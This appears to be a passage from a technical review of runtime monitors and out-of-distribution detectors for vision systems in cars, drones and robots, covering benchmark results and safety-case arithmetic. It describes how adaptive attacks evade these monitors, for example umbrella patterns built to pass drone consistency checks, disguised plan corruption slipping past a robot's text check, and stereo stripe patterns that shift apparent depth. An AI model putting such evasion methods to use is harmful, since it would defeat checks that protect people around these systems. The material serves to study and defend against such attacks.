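A benchmark of this kind can also rank monitors wrongly if it scores them on detecting unfamiliar images instead of the network's wrong labels. Guérin and colleagues scored six monitors both ways in 54 scenarios (27 sets of unusual images, each tested with two networks). The box monitor clearly caught the largest share of wrong labels but did not stand out at recognising unfamiliar images, so an engineer choosing by the second score could have passed it over.

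The monitor caught 75% of errors on average when the boxes included training images that the network mislabels, and 77% when those images were left out. Even on these test sets, with attackers unaware of the monitor, it missed nearly a quarter of the errors, and only about 68% of its rejections were justified in both cases.

In their April 2026 landing study, Dario and colleagues scored all their monitors against the errors of YOLOv5-n, a small network that looked for the runway in each image. The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that it had not seen in training. The next table gives each monitor's results as shares of the images the network got wrong and of those it got right.

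| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design range (position and attitude) | 23% | 20% |
| Image statistics (such as brightness) | 20% | 19% |
| Activation boxes | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

The design-range and image-statistics monitors were hardly better than rejecting images at random. The boxes did better, but still missed four errors in five.

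Together, the three monitors caught 48% of errors, close to the 51% expected if each caught errors independently of the others. The combined detectors of He and colleagues did much worse under attack, where images made to evade one detector often evaded the others. The difference is plausible, because nobody had searched for images that pass all three landing monitors. But combining monitors also adds up their false rejections, and a landing system that discards 39% of its correct outputs is of little use. Dario and colleagues judge the availability too low for a safety-critical system.

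They then corrupted the images. Under Gaussian noise, where the image-statistics monitor rejected nearly everything, the activation boxes failed in the opposite direction:

| Noise | Images with an error | Errors caught by boxes | Correct outputs rejected by boxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild | 32% | 12% | 17% |
| Medium | 60% | 6% | 37% |
| Strong | 82% | 6% | 46% |

At every noise level, the box monitor was more likely to reject a correct output than a wrong one. One likely reason is that it checks the internal values belonging to each runway the network reports. If noise hides the runway and the network reports nothing, the monitor has no values to check. More generally, noise can be a common cause of failure in the network and in a monitor that depends on its internal values. Image statistics are computed without the network, so they avoid this problem, but they also can't show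 whether the network handled the noise correctly.

### Out-of-distribution detectors under small perturbations

The benchmarks above include only a few simple attacks. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 out-of-distribution detectors against several attacks that targeted only the classifier. All 16 are add-ons to a finished classifier, the kind of detector a manufacturer could most easily install. The table gives AUCs for five of them on ImageNet photographs. The repeated-step and single-step attacks had a budget of 4/255.

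| Detector | Repeated steps | Single step | DeepFool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier's confidence | 0.041 | 0.705 | 0.608 |
| Energy | 0.001 | 0.744 | 0.638 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.557 | 0.684 | 0.581 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.9995 | 0.529 | 0.492 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.952 | 0.733 | 0.651 |

Under the repeated-step attack, 13 of the 16 detectors did worse than guessing. Nine had an AUC below 0.01, meaning they scored nearly every altered photograph as more familiar than the unaltered ones. Repeated steps make the classifier very confident in the wrong label, and many of these detectors use confidence as a measure of familiarity.

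A defender could also reject images that look too familiar, but the attacker can then stop earlier, as DeepFool does. All 16 detectors scored between 0.49 and 0.65 against DeepFool. The Mahalanobis detector, which scored 0.9995 against repeated steps, did no better than guessing. A safety case that quoted only the 0.9995 would be badly misleading, even about attackers who don't know the detector exists.

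An attacker who knows about the monitor can make an unfamiliar object look familiar, which hides a hazard from the monitor, or make an ordinary scene look unfamiliar, which triggers the fallback action unnecessarily. *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments* (2024) reports results for both attacks on a detector that measures how evenly the classifier spreads its confidence over the classes. On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUC was 0.899 without an attack. It fell to 0.474 when the attacker altered the familiar pictures, 0.138 when the attacker altered the unfamiliar ones, and 0.027 when the attacker altered both.

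Special training preserves some of a detector's performance under attack. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024) compares nine detectors. On CIFAR-10, four standard ones had AUCs between 0.747 and 0.951 without an attack and at most 0.006 with one. The two best robust detectors had AUCs of 0.627 and 0.695 under attack, and 0.796 and 0.788 without one. The latter two are well below the best standard detector's 0.951, so the protection makes the monitor less accurate when there is no attack, much as adversarial training does for classifiers.

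A newer method needs no retraining. ROSS, from Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, adds random noise to the input many times and scores each noisy copy with an existing detector, for which a higher score means more familiar. It then takes the median score M and the typical distance s of the scores from that median. The final score is

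min(T, M) + max(0, M − T) × (1 + λ/s),

where λ sets the size of a bonus for stable scores, and T is a threshold that 95% of familiar images exceed. Only images that already look familiar get the bonus. Without that condition, an input with steadily low scores would gain from being stable.

Stoica and colleagues report gains of up to 40 AUC points over earlier methods under attack, in both directions. Adding more noise gives more protection but worsens detection when there is no attack. They attribute part of the robustness to medians giving an attacker no gradient to follow. This is a weak reason for confidence, since attackers have broken earlier defences that hid the gradient.

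A detector's performance also depends on the classifier it monitors. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet networks and found that no detector was best in every case. With the hardest test images excluded, a third of the variation in AUC came from how well each detector suited the network it was paired with.

### Models that explain their decisions in text

Some recent driving and robot models generate a short plan or explanation before they act. A monitor can use this text as a new input, and two studies from 2026 tested whether this helps.

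In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) studied a simulated robot arm controlled by DeepThinkVLA, a model that takes camera images and an instruction, writes a plan, and then moves the arm. Their check scores the plan against the instruction. Half of the score depends on whether both name the same object, and the rest depends on the direction of movement, the state of the gripper and whether the plan is well formed.

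The check detected plans in which the object had been replaced with a random one with an AUC of 0.996. When an attacker disguised the corrupted plan by putting the right object's name back into it, the AUC fell to 0.493. In a live run, the check flagged 98.9% of the undisguised attacks but only 5.5% of the disguised ones, which was below its 6.3% false-positive rate on normal plans. Both attacks disrupted the task equally.

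The monitor was poor at detecting image perturbations, even those not designed to evade it. Against single-step attacks with budgets from 2/255 to 32/255, its AUC was between 0.55 and 0.69. The average consistency score was 0.867 on unaltered images and changed by at most 0.022 under attack. Trinh and colleagues explain that the plan and the movement both come from the same altered image, so they can both be wrong and still agree. Agreement between two outputs of one model is therefore not independent evidence that the model perceived the scene correctly.

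They then added a second signal, the Mahalanobis distance of each movement from normal ones. Under a ten-step attack at 8/255, the robot completed 49.8% of its tasks without a monitor, 48.8% with the text check alone and 42.2% with both. The monitor can only stop the robot, and every stop counts as a failure, so no monitor could have raised the completion rate. The test measures how many tasks are lost to the monitor's stops, but not whether those stops would prevent accidents.

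The study also shows that comparing monitors at one fixed threshold can be misleading. The combined monitor appeared to beat the text check by 24.6 percentage points, but at that threshold the text check stopped the robot in 40% to 67% of normal runs. The advantage disappeared when both had about the same false-positive rate.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, got more encouraging results for driving, using noise, fog and brightness changes instead of attacks. The model they tested, Alpamayo R1, plans a path of 64 points over 6.4 seconds and writes a one-sentence explanation, such as keeping distance because a vehicle is directly ahead. They ran it on 1,996 driving scenes, first clean and then degraded, and raised an alarm if any word of the explanation changed. They counted an event as unsafe if the planned path moved by more than 5 metres.

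| Degradation | Unsafe events caught | False-positive rate | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild noise | 78.7% | 4.1% | 0.873 |
| Light fog | 76.5% | 3.7% | 0.864 |
| Heavy fog | 60.0% | 10.2% | 0.749 |
| Severe noise | 63.3% | 27.1% | 0.681 |

The alarm worked best when the images were only slightly degraded. Under severe noise, the model kept writing fluent and confident explanations while its path went off course. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suspect that it falls back on phrases common in its training text when noise obscures the images.

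The main obstacle to using this alarm is that it needs a clean copy of every frame for comparison, which a car driving in fog does not have. The paper suggests comparing explanations from consecutive frames instead, or training a small classifier on the explanations, but tests neither. The model also took 8 to 15 seconds per frame on a data-centre processor.

The 5-metre threshold applies to the combined length of the shifts at all 64 points, so a shift spread evenly along the path would exceed it at about 0.6 metres per point, and many of the "unsafe" events may be harmless. The false-positive rate is the share of degraded frames below that threshold that set off the alarm, so it doesn't predict how often a deployed version would raise false alarms in clear weather.

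### Noise and attacks on the same models

Trinh and colleagues tested the same three robot models with both noise and attacks, so the two can be compared directly. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, or 51 brightness steps, while the attack could change each value by at most 8 steps.

| Model | Tasks completed, normal images | With noise | Under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT (no reasoning step) | 96.5% | 89.0% | 18.2% |
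| DeepThinkVLA (written plan) | 93.0% | 92.7% | 49.8% |
| RD-VLA (reasons without text) | 89.2% | 14.8% | 0.0% |

Clearly visible noise barely affected DeepThinkVLA, but a far smaller deliberate perturbation nearly halved its successes. A monitor of image statistics could easily flag the noise, which did this model little harm, and would probably miss the attack. The robot was still completing its tasks under the noise, so a monitor meant to catch errors had little to detect, and the consistency check's AUC of 0.463 in that test is weak evidence that it failed.

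RD-VLA shows that natural faults can be just as serious. For a model like this, a monitor that detects noisy images could prevent many failures.

### False alarms at 30 frames a second

A camera taking 30 frames a second delivers 108,000 frames an hour. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a monitor that checks every frame raises 1,080 false alarms an hour.

When attacks are rare, almost all alarms are false. Suppose an attacker alters one frame in a million, and the monitor performs as the verifier trained on adaptive attacks did on CIFAR-10, catching 39% of altered frames at a false-positive rate of 5%. Among a billion frames, 1,000 are altered and the monitor flags 390 of them. It also flags about 50 million unaltered frames, so about one alarm in 128,000 is true. A true alarm would come about once in 24 hours of driving.

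Better detection would hardly help, because even if the monitor caught every altered frame, only one alarm in 50,000 would be true. At a detection rate of 39%, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one frame in 2.6 million for half the alarms to be true.

The same arithmetic gives a higher share of justified rejections for monitors that look for ordinary errors, because such errors are much more common. The runway finder was wrong on a fifth of its images, and about 24% of the rejections by the three landing monitors together were justified.

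Voting over several frames can greatly reduce false alarms if the monitor's errors are independent from frame to frame. Suppose the same monitor raises an alarm only when it rejects at least 8 of the 30 frames in a second. The chance of a false alarm in a given second is then about 0.0085%, or one false alarm in a little over three hours. An attack that lasts the whole second triggers an alarm 95% of the time. If attacks affect one second in a million, about one alarm in 90 is true, compared with one in 128,000 without voting.

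Consecutive frames are far from independent, though. A low sun that confuses the monitor in one frame will usually confuse it in the next 29. In the extreme case, the monitor gives the same verdict on all 30 frames, and voting achieves nothing: 5% of all seconds produce a false alarm, or 180 an hour, and the detection rate stays at 39%. Between these extremes, a standard formula gives a rough idea of how many independent frames n correlated ones are worth:

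n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts on any two frames. At ρ = 0.1, 30 frames are worth about eight independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, they are worth about two.

An attacker can make the correlation between frames worse. A perturbation that evades the monitor in one frame may well evade it in the next, particularly if it comes from an object that stays in view, as in many physical attacks. An attacker who alters fewer than eight frames in a second also limits how many votes the attack itself can trigger. Voting delays the response, as a batch test does.

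The benchmarks give no value for the correlation ρ. Ferreira and colleagues showed their monitors images in random order. Priyadershi and Frtunikj degraded each frame independently, though they noted that real sensor faults persist over time. An engineer who wants to rely on voting would have to measure ρ on continuous recordings from the vehicle's own camera.

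## Tests on physical systems and the record from deployment

Most of the attacks described so far altered a stored digital image. On the road, an attacker usually can't edit the image inside the car's computer, so they have to change something in front of the camera or disturb the camera itself. A single fixed pattern then has to work across many frames as the distance, angle and light change.

Distance alone makes this difficult. In images from a camera with a focal length of 1,400 pixels, a stop sign 75 cm wide spans 105 pixels at 10 metres but only 21 pixels at 50 metres. At 50 metres, each pixel covers almost 4 cm of the sign, so finer detail disappears.

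Printing also changes a pattern, but not always enough to stop an attack. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of networks that find cars in aerial images, notes that a printed patch has lower resolution than a digital one and reflects the light around it. A printed patch on a car's roof still worked nearly as well as the digital version. It reduced an undefended network's confidence that a car was present to 0.01, while a network trained to resist such patches kept a confidence of 0.75. In a test with palm-sized replica cars, motion blur raised the undefended network's confidence only to 0.11.

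To keep working despite these changes, physical attacks mostly use patterns that people can easily see. These patterns are not small perturbations, so certified guarantees for small perturbation budgets don't cover them.

### Stickers on road signs

In physical tests, researchers first hid road signs from neural networks in 2017, and an attack called RP₂ did so with stickers in 2018. Two later attacks, SIB and FTE, also worked on networks they had not been designed for. But most of these tests used academic networks, and the few tests on commercial cars each covered only one model.

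*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested all three attacks on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only 25 mph speed limit signs, and one recognised both. Wang and colleagues had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers using two academic networks and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. They drove each car past the signs at 5 mph on a rooftop car park and counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign.

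The tests covered 30 combinations of attack, academic network, car and sign, with three runs each. Two combinations succeeded in all three runs and the other 28 failed in all three, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between academic networks.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory may be a major reason for the difference. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. An attack meant to hide a sign from such a car has to work throughout the approach, because the car can store the sign if it detects it even once.

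Suppose the car has m separate chances to store a sign, and the attack succeeds at each with probability f. Then

- the chance of hiding a real sign is fᵐ
- the chance of making the car see a false sign is 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ.

With f = 50% and m = 5, the attack hides a real sign 3% of the time but creates a false one 97% of the time. Memory therefore makes it harder to hide a real sign and easier to create a false one. The tests on commercial cars covered only attacks that hide signs.

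The next table shows how much difference memory makes, even when the attacker knows the network. The first two columns of results come from printed attacks on stop signs at up to 30 metres, each tested on the network it was designed for. The last column is from the commercial cars.

| Attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success against a system with memory | Successful combinations on commercial cars |
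| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RP₂ (2018) | 56.8% | 6.6% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 87.1% | 45.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 47.5% | 5.2% | 0 of 10 |

The RP₂ attack hid the sign in every frame taken from 25 to 30 metres away, but in only 10% of frames taken from 5 to 10 metres away, so the system had plenty of time to store the sign.

However, memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop sign, and both successful attacks were against a car that had it. The attacks may have transferred poorly to the commercial networks.

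The low speed may also have made the cars look safer than they would be in traffic. If a sign is detectable from 30 metres and the car needs a second to store it, the car has about 13 chances to do so at 5 mph but only about two at 30 mph. An attack that blocks each chance 90% of the time would hide the sign for the whole approach 24% of the time at 5 mph and 79% at 30 mph.

The overall rate of 6.67% also does not apply to an attacker who can test patterns beforehand. Someone who knew nothing about the vulnerable car's software would have found two patterns that worked every time by trying the six stop-sign patterns on it.

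### Stripes that change apparent distance

A stereo camera judges distance by comparing the views from two lenses. The same object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and its distance is

Z = f·B / s,

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the lenses and s is the shift between the two positions. The software has to find s by matching points in one image to points in the other, which is hard when the scene repeats.

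Suppose f is 700 pixels, B is 12 cm, and a fence stands 10 metres away. The correct shift is 8.4 pixels. If the posts are 4 pixels apart in the image and the software matches each post to a neighbouring post, the shift becomes 12.4 or 4.4 pixels, and the fence seems to be 6.8 or 19.1 metres away.

In September 2026, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues showed in *Illusion of Depth* that an attacker can control such errors with simple repeating patterns. They trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated. On the ZED2, a popular commercial camera, they made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. They also tested a second commercial camera, two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks and a model that combines stereo with lidar, a laser distance sensor. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered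 vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that the same basic weakness appeared across the sensors, algorithms and models.

In a driving test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of the vehicle seem closer than it was. Projecting it for half a second was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. In simulation, the attack was feasible at speeds up to 40 km/h.

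Half a second is also too short for some of the monitors that need more evidence. An attack of that length covers 15 frames at 30 frames a second, so it would end before a test on batches of 50 frames had filled its first batch. In *RACF* (2026), a patch attack on a small test car without a defence succeeded in 50% of trials when it lasted half a second, 90% when it lasted one second and 100% when it lasted three. A monitor that can detect only longer attacks would therefore miss some that succeed.

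Quick detection might not help either. If the monitor responds by braking hard, an attacker who wants the car to brake can succeed by fooling the depth estimate or setting off the monitor.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that existing defences did not work against their patterns. They propose one that uses the similarity scores from the matching step to find and suppress false depths. According to the University of Florida, the new software for traditional algorithms recognises repeated patterns and avoids choosing the wrong match, and the researchers modified the neural networks to respond differently to such patterns. This approach addresses the cause of the error directly, whether or not anyone intended the error.

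Fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, says this makes the error a safety problem even without a sophisticated attacker. A monitor that rejected every striped scene would also raise false alarms on ordinary streets.

A fault in one lens of a stereo camera can corrupt the camera's output even when the other lens is clean, because the system combines both views into a single estimate. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes a test in which researchers placed scratched glass over one lens of a commercial stereo camera and left the other clean. Part of the scene then appeared as a solid surface much closer to the camera.

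### Checking frames and cameras against each other

Some detectors check whether overlapping cameras and consecutive frames agree. A real pedestrian should appear in both cameras and still be there in the next frame, while an attack may disturb only one camera's view or a few frames.

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, built a detector on this idea. It works in four steps:

1. It takes the current and previous frames from three overlapping cameras.
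2. A small network reduces each image to 64 numbers.
3. One module compares the three cameras with each other, and another compares the two moments in time.
4. A classifier labels the current frames as normal or as one of three known attacks.

Sahu and colleagues first measured how much three attacks degrade two driving systems in a simulator. The attacks were a blur that sound waves can cause by shaking a camera's stabiliser, coloured strips from electromagnetic interference, and a digital perturbation that makes a network detect objects that aren't there. The tests ran in closed loop, meaning that each steering error changed what the cameras recorded next.

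The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence. Each collision with another vehicle, for example, multiplies the score by 0.6, so a completed route with two such collisions scores 36.

| Attack | Frames attacked | Transfuser | Interfuser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur | All | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur | Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
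| False objects, budget of 8 steps | All | 5.4 | 50 |
| False objects, budget of 8 steps | Every 11th | 60 | 42 |
| Strong interference | All | 0.3 | 60 |
| Strong interference | Every 11th | 21.6 | 100 |

At 20 frames a second, attacking every 11th frame alters fewer than two frames a second, but this often caused serious errors. A monitor that responds only after several rejected frames in a row would never respond to such an attack. However, the individual scores are noisy. Interfuser scored higher under some attacks than without one, because it drove so cautiously in the normal run that it ran out of time. All the scores also come from one route of 1,130 metres.

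Sahu and colleagues then tested the detector on 4,450 recorded samples from a route it had not seen in training. It labelled every one correctly and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a graphics processor. But its training data contained the same three attacks used in the test. A method trained only on normal images detected all the blurred samples and none of those with false objects, so an unfamiliar attack could be much harder to detect.

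Despite its perfect score, the detector could also raise many false alarms. With no errors on 1,780 normal samples, its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.17%, even if the samples were independent. At 20 frames a second, that would be about 120 false alarms an hour. The detector also wasn't run in closed loop, as the attacks were, so the study doesn't show whether its alarms would come early enough to prevent a crash, or whether stopping the car would be safer than driving on.

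### Patterns prepared in advance

Sahu and colleagues did not test the detector against an attacker who knows about it. They argue that adaptive attacks may take too much computation for a real-time system, and that background noise would make it hard to produce the necessary sound or electromagnetic signals precisely enough.

The point about precision is plausible for signals sent into a moving car, but the point about computation fails when the attacker can prepare a pattern beforehand, because the calculation can then take days.

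*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) tested prepared patterns, printed on umbrellas, against drones that follow a person. Such a drone draws a box around the person in each image and keeps its distance by keeping the box the same size, so it flies closer if the box shrinks. The patterns made the tracking software lock onto a small part of the umbrella.

They also designed versions to pass consistency checks. PercepGuard checks whether the box has moved like a pedestrian over the last ten frames. VOGUES compares the tracker's box with the output of a separate object-finding network and checks whether the person's pose changes naturally. The table shows how often each check raised an alarm, averaged over four tracking networks.

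| Check | Normal tracking | Ordinary umbrella | Attack that ignores the check | Attack designed to pass it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | – | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard became almost useless. VOGUES still raised an alarm about half the time, but it did so even more often for an ordinary umbrella. An operator who raised the threshold to avoid alarms for umbrellas would probably let most of the attacks through too. Passing the checks lowered the attack's success rate by at most about ten percentage points and sometimes raised it.

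The researchers measured these alarm rates on recorded video, adding the pattern digitally and with full knowledge of the tracking network. In separate outdoor flights, they tried their umbrellas on three commercial drones whose software they did not know. In ten flights per drone, one of the umbrellas drew a DJI Mini 4 Pro to within 9 metres six times, and caused a DJI Neo to crash six times and a HoverAir eight times. A prepared pattern can therefore affect real products, but the researchers did not test whether it can also evade a consistency check in the air.

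*AdvSerial* (2026) reports a similar result for cameras that watch pedestrians. A system that combines several frames over time filtered out earlier attacks, whose effects varied from frame to frame, but not a new attack designed to have the same effect in every frame and from every camera. Consistency checks therefore make an attack harder only if the attacker can't produce a consistent error. An attacker can do so with a printed object that several cameras see, but not easily with a fault in a single camera's electronics.

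### Interference with systems in use

Research demonstrations show which attacks are possible, but not how often anyone carries them out. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) examined eight cases that other sources had presented as real-world attacks on machine learning, most of them from a public list kept by the US organisation MITRE. None involved a vehicle, aircraft or robot. Several were academic experiments, and others were weaknesses that researchers had reported to the company concerned.

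The clearest crime among the review's eight cases was a fraud against a Chinese government tax office. The thieves used stolen photographs and fake video to pass a face recognition check and obtained $77 million. They replaced the whole face, so this was not a small perturbation. The eight cases were selected, so they can't show how common attacks are, and the review did not survey road accidents.

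People with a reason to interfere with deployed cameras do so. At a hacking conference in August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen drove a Toyota Yaris past a Flock surveillance camera. The car was wrapped in a pattern generated by computer after about 31 million trial runs. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell It Was A Car* (2026) reports his claim that the camera recorded the car but did not classify it as one. This was a single public test. The same article describes a clear sticker that leaves a number plate readable to people but confuses the software that reads it, which is closer to the original idea of a change that nobody notices. *Fighting Flock* (Schappert, 2026) reports that other people have tried to avoid these cameras with methods ranging from physical barriers to AI-generated patterns.

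Attackers who want to stop a self-driving car have much simpler methods than perturbing its inputs. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man in Denver who blocks robotaxis with his own car and then surrounds them with traffic cones. The robotaxis treat the cones as marking areas they must not enter. A perception monitor would detect no error, because the cones are real and the car recognises them correctly.

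### What a lack of reports can show

The deployment record includes an attack only if someone recognises it. When a car misses a stop sign, investigators may find a sticker on the sign, but a projected pattern disappears when the projector is turned off. They can find a digital perturbation only if the car saved the exact frame and they analyse it. Otherwise the attack looks like an ordinary perception error, particularly when a fence or a scratched lens could have caused the same error.

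What an empty record means depends strongly on how likely investigators are to recognise an attack. If they recognise every attack, even one would appear in the record. If they recognise one in 100, nearly 300 attacks could occur before the chance of an empty record falls to 5%. The surveillance cameras are an extreme case, because when the software fails to classify a vehicle, it produces no alert for anyone to investigate.

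A lack of reports is still some evidence against frequent attacks with serious results. Repeated crashes at one junction would attract attention, and so would a printed pattern left at the scene. Groups that attack for publicity or money might also make themselves known. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence against attacks that are rare or that cause only a brief, unexplained stop.

The deployment record is even less useful for predicting future attacks, because the rate of attacks could rise quickly after someone publishes a pattern that works on a popular car. An engineer can't treat the past rate as a stable failure rate.

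### Whether the protection is worth its cost

Raff and colleagues argue that most organisations don't yet need robust models. An attacker often has an easier way to reach the same goal, as with the cones in Denver, and ordinary security measures can prevent many attacks. Robust models also cost more to train and make more errors on normal inputs.

They express the last point as a comparison of expected losses. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. Let cₙ be the cost of an ordinary error and cₐ the cost of an error caused by an attack. Leaving out training costs, the robust model is worthwhile if

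p · cₐ · (A − z) > (1 − p) · cₙ · z.

The left side is the loss from attacks that the robust model avoids, and the right side is the loss from its additional ordinary errors. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the condition reduces to p·A > z. If the non-robust model has an accuracy of 95% and 1% of inputs are attacked, the robust model would need an accuracy above 94.05%.

Current classifiers fall far short of this condition when attacks are rare. On CIFAR-10, z is 5.9 points for the most robust classifier, so at equal costs about one input in 17 would have to be an attack. The formula also assumes that attacks add nothing to the robust model's error rate, which favours that model, since even the leading one fails on about a quarter of attacked pictures.

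The result changes if errors caused by attacks do much more harm than ordinary errors. If they do 1,000 times as much, the robust model becomes worthwhile when about one input in 16,000 is an attack. If they do a million times as much, the threshold falls to about one in 16 million, or one frame in roughly 150 hours of driving at 30 frames a second. Such ratios are conceivable for a car because most ordinary errors on single frames are harmless, while an attacker can choose to cause errors at a busy junction. But nobody has measured either the ratio or the rate of attacks, so the formula can't determine whether the robust model is worthwhile for vehicles.

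Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others. In their case studies, they also found robust models most useful after a data theft, or when a product reaches users who can take it apart. Their example is antivirus software, which anyone can install and study. A car sold to the public is in much the same position, although researchers disagree about how easily an attacker could extract its software. Wang and colleagues knew of no generally effective way to extract the software from commercial sign recognition systems, while Xie and colleagues consider extraction feasible for commercial drones.

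Some of the cheaper measures that Raff and colleagues recommend also don't suit a car. One is to require customers to register before they submit images, but a carmaker can't control who puts an object beside the road. Another is to check a random sample of outputs later and correct any errors, but by then a car that missed a stop sign may already have crashed.

Small perturbations to road signs remain a concern even though easier attacks exist, because they can be harder to notice. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag, but human drivers and pedestrians will notice and may report it. A clear sticker that affects only the software could stay in place for weeks.

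## What a safety argument may assume about a monitor

Before a car or aircraft goes on sale, its maker has to argue, with evidence, that it is safe enough. This is hard to do for a learned perception component, so engineers often base the argument on a monitor and a fallback instead.

In runtime assurance, a trusted mechanism overrides an untrusted pilot or controller only when safety requires it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) introduces the idea with an incident over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system saved him by detecting the coming collision, levelling the wings and pulling up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

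### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is one form of runtime assurance. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three components:

- a high-performance controller, such as a neural network, which nobody has shown to be safe
- a simpler safe controller, which may do no more than stop the vehicle
- a monitor, which decides which of the two is in charge.

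The monitor needs a switching rule. The version in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) predicts where the system will be one time step ahead if it follows the untrusted command:

- If the predicted state lies in the safe set, the command goes ahead.
- Otherwise, the backup command replaces it.

The safe set contains only the states from which the system can avoid harm indefinitely, so a system that has not yet crashed may already be outside it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, where no controller can prevent the crash.

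Suppose a car is driving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. It needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop, so at this speed the safe set begins 25 metres from the obstacle. The monitor checks ten times a second, so the car covers 2 metres between checks. At 30 metres, the car will be 28 metres away at the next check, so the neural network keeps control. Once the distance drops below 27 metres, the car would be outside the safe set at the next check, so the monitor brakes and the car stops in time.

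This proof does not depend on the neural network, so engineers can replace the network without verifying the system again, which explains much of the appeal of Simplex. However, in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) point out that the learned controller can run only inside the region where engineers have certified the safe controller. If the calculated region covers only part of the true one, the monitor takes over earlier than necessary. Jäger and colleagues address this by recalculating the region for the current conditions and choosing among several safe controllers. Nesti and colleagues add that alternating between two controllers can itself make a system unstable.

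However, the proof depends on the distance measurement. Suppose the distance comes from a stereo camera that overestimates it by 20 metres, the largest error of this kind that Bhupathiraju and colleagues produced with simple patterns. The monitor applies its rule correctly, but it brakes only when the obstacle is less than 7 metres away, and the car hits the obstacle at more than 60 km/h. The F-16's system avoids this problem because it compares the aircraft's position and motion with a stored terrain map and doesn't have to recognise anything in an image.

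Protecting the monitor's software does not protect its inputs. Nesti and colleagues run the neural network and the monitor in separate compartments of one computer, so that an intruder in the network's compartment cannot reach the monitor. But an altered road sign enters through the camera, and if the monitor relies on the same network's output, separating the compartments does not help. Nesti and colleagues leave detectors of adversarial and unfamiliar inputs to future work.

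### Multiplying two failure rates

A safety argument for a monitored system usually contains this calculation:

P(undetected failure) = P(error) × P(miss given error).

If the classifier errs on 1 input in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1 error in 100, then 1 input in 100,000 produces an undetected error. At 30 frames a second, that is about one undetected error an hour, although most errors on single frames do no harm. According to Hobbs and colleagues, commercial aviation counts a failure as "extremely improbable" at around one in a billion flight hours.

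The formula is always true, but it gives a wrong answer when the miss rate comes from one set of errors and the system goes on to make another. Suppose the 1% comes from tests in clear weather, but half of the car's errors happen in fog, where the monitor misses half of them. The true miss rate is then 25.5%, and undetected errors are about 26 times as common as the engineer calculated. Even without an attack, fog made the classifier and the monitor fail together, which is a common-cause failure.

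An adaptive attacker searches for inputs that make the classifier fail and the monitor miss the failure, so the attack is a common-cause failure by design. In the last row of the table, the classifier's 90% failure rate on altered frames under such an attack is an assumption. The 57% miss rate is the share of successful adversarial examples that bypassed Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

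| Conditions | Errors | Errors missed | Undetected errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As tested, clear weather | 0.1% | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Half of the errors in fog | 0.1% | 25.5% | 1 in 3,900 |
| Adaptive attack | 90% | 57% | 1 in 2 |

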